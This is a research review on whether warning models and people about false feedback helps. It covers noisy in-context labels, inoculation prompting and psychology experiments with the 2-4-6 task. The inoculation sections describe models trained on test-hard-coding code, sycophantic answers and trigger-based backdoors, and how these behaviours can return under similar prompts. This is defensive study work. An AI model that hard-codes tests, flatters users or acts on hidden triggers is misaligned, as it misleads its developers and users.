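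Kossen and colleagues also tested telling models about wrong labels, in the extreme case where every label was swapped. One instruction, for example, stated that negative means positive and positive means negative. On film reviews, the instructions helped LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B when the prompt contained few examples. None of them helped when there were many examples, and they had little effect on Llama-2-70B. All of these models are now old, and Kossen and colleagues expected more capable ones to follow such instructions better. The instructions also told the models exactly what to do with each label, which a warning that some labels are wrong would not do.

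Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, put a separate warning beside each label. They trained a small classifier on clean labels for a tenth of the data, then used it to mark each example label as "high" or "low" confidence. They also trained another model, GPT-2-large, to read all ten examples together and correct their labels. These are the accuracies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, in percent:

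| Example labels | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.4 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| With "high" or "low" beside them | 78.2 | 77.2 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 53.4 | 58.3 |
| Corrected | 78.4 | 77.7 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 76.2 |

The confidence words helped somewhat when many labels were wrong, but much less than corrected labels did. They raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.1 points on a five-level sentiment task and changed it by between −0.6 and +1.7 points on hate speech. The team did warn the correcting model, instructing it to give the labels in order "while correcting it if it's wrong", but they had also trained it on examples with planted errors and the right answers.

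Training on wrong labels can teach a model how much to rely on labels. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained small networks to infer a linear formula from numerical examples. Networks trained on noisy values made smaller errors when the examples in the prompt were very noisy. This is a toy problem, however. Networks trained without noise did badly when a few values were wrong by a large amount, and such errors resemble flipped labels more than small random deviations do.

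Nobody seems to have published a test of simply telling a reward model or an AI judge that some of its labels may be wrong. Such a test would compare prompts with and without the warning, keeping the judge, the examples and the flipped labels the same. The warning might plausibly make the judge rely more on its existing preferences and less on the examples. That would help when those preferences already lead to the right answer. But if the judge favours long answers and the examples are meant to teach it that this developer prefers short ones, the warning could lead it to ignore the examples.

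### Naming the flaw in the training prompt

A more specific sentence can change what a model learns. In October 2025, two teams published a method called inoculation prompting, for cases where the developer knows that the training answers share a flaw. The developer adds an instruction to produce that flaw to the training prompts. The model learns to produce the flaw when instructed to, and is less likely to learn it as a general habit. The developer removes the instruction before people use the model.

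Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in four settings:

| Task | Flaw in the training answers | Example of an added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python functions | The code passes the visible test by hard-coding its answer | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" |
| Rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 | Reviews that mention ambiance always get 3 or 4, and others 0 to 2 | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" |
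| Find greatest common divisors | The user is always right, so the model learns to agree | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" |
| Reply to Reddit posts | The persuasive replies are also abusive | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" |

In the Python setting, every training solution was a cheat, but the model could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the flawed answers. With two of the four instructions tested, it wrote more correct solutions after training than before. For restaurant reviews, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern. Most instructions that described the user as correct made the model agree less often with wrong sums, usually with a small loss of mathematical accuracy. On Reddit, four of five instructions reduced abuse more than a polite instruction given only at test time did.

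The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in the instruction for the divisor problems made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the flaw before training. In four of five cases, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how much it later helped, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction brought out any cheating before training, but some still worked.

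They also tried something closer to a general warning. They trained the model on the unchanged divisor problems, which taught it to agree with the user, and warned it only at test time that the user might be wrong. The best of seven such prompts reduced agreement with wrong answers only slightly.

The other team, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), compared vague and specific wording directly in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code. Whenever the code was insecure, the request contained a trigger, which was an unusual string of characters. After training, the trigger also made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The instruction "You are being finetuned to have an unusual behaviour" did little to prevent this. An instruction that described the unusual behaviour as occurring only when a request contained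 an unusual token worked well, even though it did not quote the trigger.

The developer added the same instruction to every example and did not need to know which ones were poisoned. The instruction described a condition that the model could check in each example, so it was more informative than a warning like "16% of labels are wrong", which doesn't indicate where the errors are. For preference labels, a similar instruction would be "raters often prefer the longer answer even when it is worse", which casts doubt only on labels that favor the longer answer.

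*Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes an apparent exception. Anthropic found that general instructions work well in reinforcement learning when the model trains on answers it has just written, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed specific instructions for answers written in advance. Preference datasets usually consist of answers written in advance, so the exception may not apply to them.

### Explaining away a preference

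Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the flawed answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to preference data and calls it "explaining away". It starts from the result behind DPO that training to the optimum adds reward/β to an answer's log-probability, up to a constant for each prompt.

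If raters like both correct answers and flattering ones, the reward is roughly the sum of a part for correctness and a part for flattery. An instruction to flatter makes flattering answers more likely before training begins, so training has to add only the rest of the flattery that the reward favors.

For example, suppose that β = 0.1 and that the instruction raises the log-probability of a flattering answer by 20 relative to a plain one. If DPO measures the change from the starting model run without the instruction, a label that prefers the flattering answer begins at a margin of 2 instead of 0, and its gradient weight falls from 0.50 to 0.12. A label that prefers the plain answer begins at a margin of −2, and its weight rises to 0.88. A label between two equally flattering answers keeps its weight of 0.50. The instruction changes the relative weights even though it is the same on every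 record, because it mentions a feature that differs between answers.

The effect depends on whether the starting probabilities are also calculated with the instruction included. In standard DPO they are, if the developer simply adds the instruction to the prompts in the dataset. Every margin then begins at zero and every weight at 0.50, so any benefit must come from the model learning to flatter only when the instruction is present.

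Bhalla and colleagues tested the method by altering 5% of the data for each of two training stages, supervised training and then DPO, to teach a Llama model an unwanted trait. The five traits included overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins. Inoculation prompting substantially reduced the traits, as did two methods that need no instruction. One steers the model's internal activations towards the trait during training, and the other, reward shaping, subtracts a measure of the trait from the reward:

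corrected reward = reward − λ × trait score

In a separate test on formatting habits, such as too much bold type, reward shaping and removing the offending text were the most consistent methods. Reward shaping also suits a reward model that outputs only a score. A developer who can measure flattery can subtract it directly, without relying on the model to interpret a sentence correctly. But λ has to be about right, since too large a value would penalise answers that are both pleasant and correct.

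### Habits that return

If inoculation works by linking a flaw to an instruction, a similar instruction may bring the flaw back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this on models whose training data led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. One inoculation prompt asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. None of the inoculated models identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so 90% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. Some paraphrases of the prompt also had a substantial effect. For models trained with a different inoculation prompt, about adopting an unexpected character, even seemingly unrelated prompts could bring the behaviour back.

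*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) linked misbehaviour to an invented word, but ordinary words with similar associations also raised it. On questions like those in training, a measure of misalignment rose from 0.21 without a cue to 0.51 with "quarantine" and 0.43 with "simulation". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts tend to bring a habit back when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the habit's return better than similarity of wording did. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it suggests that a developer can't find the risky prompts just by looking for similar words.

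A second criticism concerns how researchers measure success. A model that is always trained with one fixed sentence and then tested without it may show less of everything it has learned, good or bad. Riché and Warncke's *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examined this in seven set-ups and found that even arbitrary sentences can keep learned behaviour from carrying over to prompts without them. Rewording the instruction from one example to the next let more of both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour carry over.

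Adding a control with an irrelevant sentence fixes the comparison. Wichers and colleagues included such controls, for example "Answer in English", and these did much worse than instructions that named the flaw. Merely changing the prompt therefore cannot explain all of their results, though it may explain some of the improvement. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much, because the effect varies strongly between set-ups.

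Suppressing a bad habit also does not teach a model the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the divisor task to remove shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim. A reward model could have the same problem. If all of its labels favoured flattering answers, telling it that the flattery was a mistake would not teach it which answers were correct.

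It is also unclear how much the method depends on telling the model anything. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained to produce the flaw. They attached it while the model learned its task, then removed it. Averaged over nine set-ups, the adapters gave a somewhat better trade-off than inoculation prompts between keeping wanted behaviour and suppressing unwanted behaviour, though the uncertainty was large. They also worked where a prompt could not bring out the flaw, such as when a safety-trained model refused to write hate speech. An adapter doesn't tell the model that the data are flawed, so inducing the flaw during training seems to be enough.

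### Different sentences for different examples

The results so far use the same instruction on every example. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They assumed that the developer can identify a small clean subset, 5% of the data in their main tests, and repeated those examples to make up a quarter of training. They gave the clean examples a variety of prompts that did not ask for the flaw, and gave all the others the inoculation prompt.

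Averaged over six set-ups, the model showed the flaw less often and kept more of the wanted behaviour than a model trained with a uniform instruction. Repeating the clean examples does not fully explain this, because the results were worse when the team repeated them just as often but put the inoculation prompt on every example. These two runs differed only in which sentence accompanied which example, so the difference in results came from information about individual examples.

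Treating flawed examples as clean caused the model to learn much more of the flaw, while treating clean examples as flawed had little effect. A developer who is unsure about an example is therefore safer putting it with the flawed ones.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe the quality of the feedback instead of asking for a flaw. Each training prompt describes the evaluator. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator than any in the training data and hopes the model will behave accordingly.

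In the first experiment, a Llama model learned to write about politics from articles with a strong or moderate slant to the left or right. Each prompt named the slant of its article. In the test, the prompt described the evaluator as "UNBIASED", a label the model had never seen in training. An AI judge rated 64.8% of its responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels that no longer matched the articles. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop. The judge was closely related to the model that had written the training articles, which may have affected the ratings.

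The shuffled run comes closest here to testing a warning that some labels are wrong without identifying which ones. Its prompts contained the same kinds of description, from which a reader could have inferred that the articles were slanted, but not which way each one leaned. These descriptions brought no improvement.

The second experiment was about agreeing with the user. A Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition was correct. Its reward depended on how suggestible the evaluator was, given by a number s that varied from 0.5 to 1.5 during training:

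| The user's answer is | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

If s is evenly spread over this range, approving a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so a model that isn't given s gains nothing on average by checking the sum. If the prompt includes s, the model can learn that rejecting wrong answers earns more whenever s is below 1.

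At test time, the team set the stated suggestibility to 0%. Averaged over nine runs, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers and had an accuracy of 73.8%. Without labels, it approved 47.9% of wrong answers and its accuracy was 51.5%. With shuffled labels, the figures were 47.6% and 48.4%. Six of the nine runs learned to use the label well, but three did not.

The test was also easier than it may look because about half of the training range already rewarded the model for rejecting wrong answers, so it only had to continue a pattern it had seen. A reward model that learns from raters who always favour long answers would have no such examples. Harris and colleagues trained models that write answers, but a developer could use the same approach for a reward model by adding each rater's estimated reliability to the record and scoring new answers as if a perfectly reliable rater were judging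 them. If every rater in the data shared a mistake, the model would have to guess what a perfect rater would do differently.

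## What people do when told that some feedback is false

Psychologists have been warning people about false feedback in experiments since about 1980. In most of these experiments, people could choose their own tests and repeat any test whose result they distrusted, whereas a reward model has to learn from whatever labels the developer collects.

### Finding a rule when some answers are false

Many of the experiments use the 2-4-6 task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a secret rule. The participant proposes other triples, hears whether each one fits, and announces the rule when sure of it. Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most people first think of something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two, and propose triples that fit their idea, such as 8-10-12. They hear "yes" each time,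 but that answer is consistent with both their rule and Wason's. A triple like 3-4-11 would teach them more, because it breaks the narrow rule and still gets a "yes".

When all the answers are true, a single contrary answer refutes a proposed rule. If a random fifth of the answers are false, some will contradict even the right rule. Someone who believed every answer would have a 20% chance of rejecting the right rule on each test, and an 89% chance of doing so within ten tests. Knowing about the errors should help, but it also gives people an excuse to ignore any answer that contradicts a wrong rule.

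### A warning when every answer is true

In *How the possibility of error affects falsification on a task*, Gorman (1986) asked groups of four people to find two related rules by proposing tests. He told them that between 0 and 20% of the answers they got might be wrong, though all the answers were correct. He urged some groups to propose tests that agreed with their ideas, some to propose tests that would contradict them, and some just to keep testing. The groups that tried to contradict their ideas had done significantly better than the others in an earlier experiment without the warning, but they did not in this one.

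About 60% of the time, groups dismissed contrary results as errors and kept their idea. About 40% of the time, they correctly recognised that there were no errors, but they had spent so long repeating tests to check for them that they did not test their ideas properly. The few successful groups both tried to contradict their ideas and repeated tests.

The repeats were a reasonable response to a vague warning. A range of 0 to 20% includes the possibility that nothing is wrong, but a group has to repeat tests to find out. If a fifth of the answers were false, a repeated test would still give the same answer 68% of the time, and the chance of seeing no contradiction would fall below 5% only after eight repeats.

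Gorman (1989), in *Error, Falsification and Scientific Inference*, ran four more experiments to find out whether repeating tests stops people from using possible errors to protect their ideas. In the first three, some participants heard the same warning and others did not, and again there were no actual errors. In the first experiment, warned participants proposed significantly more triples. In the second, which added colours and letters to the task, they proposed more triples and also repeated the same ones more often. The third limited the number of tests and made each answer depend on earlier triples, which made repeats harder to use. In that experiment, unwarned participants found the rule significantly more often.

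The fourth experiment added a group that heard the warning and did receive 20% false answers. This group found the rule significantly less often than the others, took longer and repeated more tests.

### When a fifth of the answers really are false

Penner and Klahr (1996), in *When to trust the data*, studied real errors in more detail, with 120 psychology students. Half of them heard that some answers might be false, but no more than one in five on average, and then received false answers on a fifth of their tests. The other half heard no warning and received only true answers. The students wrote down their current idea before each test and could mark any answer they suspected. These are the results:

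| | No warning, no errors | Warning and 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Found the complete rule | 48% | 17% |
| Found at least the core of the rule | 71% | 28% |
| Average number of tests | 10.6 | 22.1 |
| Changed their idea after a contrary answer | 73% | 60% |

The warned students ran twice as many tests and still did much worse, but this doesn't show that they reasoned badly. A yes-or-no answer that is wrong 20% of the time carries at most 28% as much information as one that is always right, so they would have needed at least 3.6 times as many tests to get the same information. Even a perfect reasoner would have been at a disadvantage after only 22 tests. The factor is larger than the 2.8 for close preferences because, without errors, these answers would have left no doubt.

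Half of the students in each group looked for a rule about animals instead of numbers, starting from the example mouse, cow, elephant. False answers were particularly harmful when the rule was "mammals in increasing order of size". Students given true answers often found the core of this rule, but many of those given false answers proposed rules that had nothing to do with it. When the corresponding number rule was "consecutive even numbers between 2 and 100", almost everyone at least thought of the core. The ideas about numbers were all arithmetical, while the ideas about animals involved size, appearance, habitat and even the number of letters in their names. False answers may do more damage when people have less prior knowledge to narrow down the possibilities.

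Having the wrong ideas beforehand did not help, however. In a second experiment, Penner and Klahr asked 59 students to find the rule about even numbers, and had half of them list possible rules before they started. Nobody listed the right one. With false answers, only 7% found the complete rule, whether or not they had made a list. With true answers, 29% of those who had made a list found it, compared with 53% of those who had not.

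### Which answers people dismiss

Gorman and, before him, Kern (1982) concluded that people use the possibility of error to protect their ideas. Kern's participants were told that about 25% of results would be wrong. In both studies, people questioned results that contradicted their ideas more often than results that supported them. Penner and Klahr object that this may be a sensible response to an unusual task.

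Wason's rule is so broad that most triples people think of will fit it. True answers are then mostly "yes", and a "no" is likely to be false. Suppose that people test only triples that fit their current idea, and that a fifth of the answers are false:

| Share of tested triples that fit the true rule | Chance that a "no" is false | Chance that a "yes" is false |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, as with a broad rule | 59% | 4% |
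| 40%, as with a narrow rule | 14% | 27% |

With the broad rule, someone who dismisses every "no" will be right more often than not. People may do this without being attached to an idea, simply because they notice that "no" is rare and remember that errors are rare too. With the narrow rule, dismissing every "no" is wrong 86% of the time.

Penner and Klahr therefore gave half of their students a broad rule and half a narrow one. Of the answers that students marked as errors, 64% were contrary ones with the broad rules and 48% with the narrow rules. Students also recognised similar shares of the false "no" answers (64%) and the false "yes" answers (58%).

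This weakens the older conclusion without refuting it. With the narrow rules, warned students heard "no" nearly twice as often as "yes" when they tested triples that fitted their idea, which suggests that most of the errors were false "yes" answers. If so, unbiased students would have marked mainly "yes" answers as errors, and an even split means they were still too suspicious of contrary answers. They were also less willing than unwarned students to change their idea after a contrary answer (the 60% and 73% in the first table).

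The second experiment used only a narrow rule, and 66% of the answers that students marked as errors contradicted their idea. Penner and Klahr acknowledge that this fits the older conclusion. But the same students changed their idea after 73% of contradicting answers, compared with 66% for students who had heard no warning, and this difference was not significant. People seem to vary a lot in how they use a warning, and overall they seem moderately inclined to suspect answers that contradict their ideas.

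Penner and Klahr think that people accept feedback by default and question it only as they gain confidence in an idea. The mixture loss works similarly, since it discounts a label only once the model has learned enough to predict the opposite. In both cases, correct feedback can be discounted if the person's idea or the model's prediction is wrong.

### Repeating a doubtful test

Half of the warned students in the first experiment never repeated a test. The rest repeated between one and 15 tests, and the whole group repeated 8% of tests on average. Only two of the unwarned students repeated any, which makes sense because repeating a test adds no information when every answer is true.

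The students who did repeat tests chose well, as the original answer had been false in 48% of those cases, compared with 20% of all answers. This choice affects what a student can conclude when the second answer contradicts the first. If the student picked the test at random, each answer is equally likely to be the false one. If the first answer already had a 48% chance of being false, a contradiction raises that chance to 79%, and a matching answer lowers it to 19%.

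Students who found the complete rule repeated 12% of their tests, compared with 7% for those who did not find it, but the difference was not significant. The successful students recognised every false "no" they received, while the others recognised 56%. It is hard to tell which came first, because recognising errors helps people find the rule, and knowing the rule makes the errors obvious.

Successful and unsuccessful students differed more clearly in the kind of test they ran. Across warned and unwarned students, 24% of successful students' tests used triples that didn't fit their current idea, compared with 12% of unsuccessful students' tests. This resembles the strategy of Gorman's few successful groups, who looked for contrary evidence and checked it when they found it.

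In its first two experiments, *Error rates and uncertainty reduction in rule discovery* (2020) again found that people did worse when some answers were false and they had been told to expect this. In the third, participants also received feedback on how much their triples had reduced the uncertainty about the rule, and the harm from errors no longer appeared. This feedback is much more informative than a warning because it tells people how much their evidence has narrowed down the rule, which they would have to work out themselves if given only an error rate.

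### Sources that lie at a known rate

In the 2-4-6 experiments, any answer could be false. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026) told participants how often each of several sources lied. The first study had 104 participants and the main study had 204.

In the main study, participants repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. One of three computerised sources then reported whether they had won, and they never saw the true outcome themselves. The first source's reports were always true, the second's were true 75% of the time, and the third's were true half the time. Participants knew which source would report before they chose a machine. They had to pass a quiz on the sources' accuracy before starting, and their bonus depended on the true outcomes.

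An ideal learner who knows nothing about a machine starts with a 50% estimate of its chance of paying out. One report of a win should raise the estimate to 67% if the source is always right, and to 58% if the source is right 75% of the time. A report from the third source should leave the estimate at 50%, because that source is right only half the time.

Participants learned most from the truthful source and least from the random one, but in the main study they did not ignore the random one completely. They were about five percentage points more likely to choose a machine again after this source had reported a win than after it had reported a loss, and this made their choices less accurate. They knew that its reports were false half the time, but the researchers had not explicitly told them that this made the reports worthless.

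The smaller study found no evidence that participants learned from the random source. They dealt with one pair of machines at a time, while participants in the main study had to keep track of three. Vidal-Perez and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to filter out worthless reports when they have more to remember, but the studies also differed in other ways.

People also reacted to the truthful source more strongly than an ideal learner would have. This may be partly because the ideal learner forgets nothing, while people who have lost track of earlier reports may rely heavily on the latest one. But the truthful source also had a greater effect when the report just before it, on the same pair of machines, came from a less reliable source. The order of the sources was random, so the contrast between them probably caused the difference. A warning about some sources can therefore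 make people trust the others too much.

The researchers also estimated separately how much people learned from good and bad news. The table shows how far one report moved the log-odds of choosing the same machine again, upwards after a reported win and downwards after a reported loss:

| Source | Reported win | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right half the time | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Right 75% of the time | 0.85 | 0.14 |
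| Always right | 1.83 | 1.25 |

With the two sources that sometimes lied, people learned from reported wins but not measurably from reported losses. This looks like another case of dismissing unwelcome feedback, since a loss suggests they chose poorly. A habit of repeating choices would look similar, because it adds to the effect of a reported win and works against that of a reported loss. In simulations, this habit produced a weaker version of the pattern. The gap between learning from wins and learning from losses was about as large for the truthful source, and was larger for the sources that sometimes lied only relative to how much people learned from them overall.

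Participants gave more weight to some reports than to others from the same source, favoring those that were more likely to be true given what they already believed. This held even after the researchers allowed for the source and for a preference for good news. For example, suppose someone believes that a machine pays out 75% of the time, and a source that is right 75% of the time reports the result. A reported win has a 90% chance of being true, while a reported loss has only a 50% chance.

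The stated rates are localized information because they distinguish one source from another. A learner who knew only that a quarter of all reports were false would have to treat the truthful source and the random one alike. A rough measure values a label with error rate ε at (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one. By that measure, 1,000 reports would be worth 250 true ones to this learner, and about 417 to a learner who knows the rate for each source.

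### The comparison these experiments leave out

To find out whether a warning helps, researchers would have to give two groups the same false feedback and warn only one of them. The 2-4-6 experiments don't do this:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| All answers true | Control groups | Gorman (1986); Gorman (1989), all four experiments |
| Some answers false | None | Gorman (1989), fourth experiment; Penner and Klahr; *Error rates and uncertainty reduction in rule discovery* |

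Gorman's work measures how much harm a false alarm does. Penner and Klahr compare students who had both errors and a warning with students who had neither, so the fall from 48% to 17% combines the effects of the two. The warning would have helped if only 5% of unwarned students had found the rule despite the errors, and hurt if 30% had.

The closest thing to the missing comparison is a brain-recording experiment in *Adaptive behaviour and feedback processing integrate experience and instruction in reinforcement learning* (Schiffer, Siletti and colleagues, 2017). Participants had to learn which of two keys went with each of two pictures, and the correct pairing could reverse once during a block. Before each block, they read that the feedback would be "reliable" or "unreliable". In half of the blocks, the feedback was right 75% of the time whichever word they had read. In the other half, to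 make the words believable, it was right 87.5% of the time after "reliable" and 62.5% after "unreliable".

In the blocks with identical feedback, people changed their response after 16% of negative signals when the feedback was labeled "reliable" and 12% when it was labeled "unreliable". After a reversal, they took 4.9 trials to settle on the new pairing under the "reliable" label and 6.1 under the "unreliable" label, a difference just short of significance. Accuracy was also higher under the "reliable" label, at 86% against 80% before the reversal and 74% against 67% after it, but neither difference was significant. Negative feedback produced a larger brain response about a quarter of a second after it appeared when people believed it was reliable.

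The warning therefore made people react less to feedback, and there is no sign that it improved their choices. But the evidence is limited. The analysis included only 15 people, and all of them knew that feedback was sometimes wrong, so the experiment compares a stronger warning with a weaker one. The stronger warning was also somewhat exaggerated, since feedback labeled "unreliable" was right 69% of the time on average.

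In another experiment, Schiffer and colleagues told people whether the pairing would probably change or probably stay the same. Those who expected a change adapted faster when it came, but made more mistakes in the second half of blocks where nothing changed. Contrary feedback can be wrong, or it can mean that the world has changed, and a warning about one possibility affects how quickly people believe the other.

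Direct comparisons exist for a related problem, in which the feedback is true but the outcomes are partly random. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978), in *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks*, had people learn to predict an outcome from a single, loosely related clue. Telling them that the relationship was probabilistic did not lead them to use statistical strategies, and telling them to use such strategies did not improve their predictions. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1980), in *Content and consistency in probabilistic inference tasks*, got the same result and concluded that people lack the mental capacity to carry out a statistical strategy, even when they know they should. A corrected loss carries out the required calculation exactly, so this explanation does not apply to it, and the failure of a warning with people is weak evidence that one would fail with a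 reward model.

People may also work out for themselves that feedback is imperfect. *Feedback discounting in probabilistic categorization* (Sewell, Warren and colleagues, 2018) reports that learners gradually give feedback less weight when they can't avoid some errors however well they know the task. If so, a warning would matter mainly at the start, before they have learned this from experience.

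But noticing that something is wrong may not be enough. In *The effects of system failure error on predictions* (O'Connor, Doherty and Tweney, 1989), people made predictions from two clues and saw five readings of each, which showed them how much the readings varied. In one condition, on 30% of trials, one of the clues included readings that had nothing to do with what it was supposed to measure. People made worse predictions in this condition, even though the outcome was easier to predict from the data.

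A warning seems to work better when people have other evidence to rely on. In the first experiment of *The role of task experience and prior knowledge* (Buekers and Magill, 1995), people practised timing a movement 400 times, with either correct feedback on their accuracy or none. Half of each group then received false feedback, which misled both groups at the time. A week later, it still affected those who had practised without feedback, but not those who had practised with correct feedback.

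In the second experiment, Buekers and Magill told people before they began that the feedback might be wrong. The warning protected them in later tests only if practice had alternated between trials with false feedback and trials with none. The trials without feedback probably let them judge the timing with their own senses and compare that with the false feedback. A reward model has no comparable check if all its labels come from raters who share a bias.

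## General warnings and marked errors in advice and news

In the experiments on feedback, people had to learn a rule or find the better slot machine from answers that might be false. Warnings are more common in the simpler case where someone only has to decide whether to accept a recommendation or a report. Many chatbots, for example, carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Like a flip rate given alone, the notice doesn't identify which answers are wrong. People may respond by checking answers more carefully, or they may just trust all of them less.

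To tell these reactions apart, researchers have to measure how often people accept true items as well as false ones. A warning makes people more discerning if they accept fewer false items and as many true ones as before. If they accept fewer of both, it may only have made them more distrustful. Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right:

| User | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions |
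|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 90% | 60% | 80 |
| More discerning | 90% | 30% | 86 |
| More distrustful | 60% | 30% | 62 |

The distrustful user rejects as much bad advice as the discerning one, but makes 18 more mistakes than before the warning. Right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one here, so a one-point drop in acceptance of right advice cancels a four-point drop in acceptance of wrong advice. When errors are rarer, people have to be more selective about what they doubt for a warning to reduce their mistakes.

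### An AI adviser that kept making the same mistake

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to play doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Each picture showed a tissue sample with dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on ten of them, always those with one mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light. None of these ten were among the first ten samples, so that people would not distrust the AI from the start. Participants then judged 25 samples without the AI, which showed whether they had learned to make the same mistake.

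In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people read either that AI can reduce human error or the same sentence followed by a warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. These are the error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong:

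| Experiment | Information | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The information had a modest effect in the first two experiments, where it accounted for about 4% of the variation in errors that other factors did not explain. The figure was 14.5% in the third experiment, but mainly because people without the AI did much better than everyone else. They made almost no mistakes on these samples, so an attentive participant could have caught all the AI's errors. With the AI's help, even people who had read the warning got a third of these samples wrong.

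The same warning cut errors by 13 points in the second experiment but by only 3 in the third, where the difference was not significant. Once the AI was off in the third experiment, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning protected people at that stage, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that never had help. Better evidence for a lasting benefit is that warned people made fewer errors after the AI was off in all three experiments. The warning did not measurably change how people judged new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they could classify only by guessing or by following the AI's earlier pattern.

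The wording of the accuracy figure may matter less than the paper suggests. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the error rate ("20% wrong") over the equivalent "80% correct" because only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group. That advantage appeared only in the second half of the assisted samples, and the two informed groups did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.997). The "80% correct" group also estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 35% of the time, compared with 27% for the "20% wrong" group, which is the opposite of what we would expect if "80% correct" had made the AI seem more reliable. Earlier studies disagree about whether such wording matters.

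On samples where the AI was right, warned and unwarned people made about equally few errors, as we would expect if the warnings made people more discerning. But this is weak evidence, because people could see the right diagnosis for themselves and could ignore good advice without making more errors.

Misjudging the AI's error rate does not explain why people followed its mistakes. The AI was wrong 17% of the time, and the uninformed students in the first experiment followed its mistakes most often, even though their average estimate of 22% was the closest to the true rate. In the third experiment, over 80% of the people who had the AI's help said they had noticed errors, with or without a warning. Telling people to check samples with nearly equal numbers of dark and light cells might have helped more, but none of the experiments tried this.

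### When people trust good advice less

The harm a warning does is easier to judge on harder tasks, because people then need the advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify the information, with red highlighting on words where the model's uncertainty was high, or in a form that left them to work out the recommended answer themselves.

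The table shows how often people followed advice that disagreed with their first answer. For the jars, people followed the advice if they moved more than halfway from their first answer to the recommended number.

| Task | Form of the advice | Followed when it would help | Followed when it would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Logic | Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Logic | Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
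| Logic | Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |
| Jars | Plain | 80% | 61% |
| Jars | Reminder to verify | 74% | 53% |
| Jars | Uncertain words highlighted | 80% | 58% |
| Jars | Answer left implicit | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, the reminder led people to follow less bad advice without following less good advice, as a good warning should. On the jellybean jars, it led them to follow less of both. This may be because people can check an argument step by step but cannot count jellybeans hidden behind others. The logic result could also be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and this one was barely statistically significant.

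Bo and colleagues judge the interventions mainly by dividing how often people follow good advice by how often they follow bad advice. The reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 on the logic questions, but distrust alone can also raise it. Someone who follows 10% of good advice and 5% of bad advice has a ratio of 2, higher than any group's in the study, but ignores 90% of the good advice.

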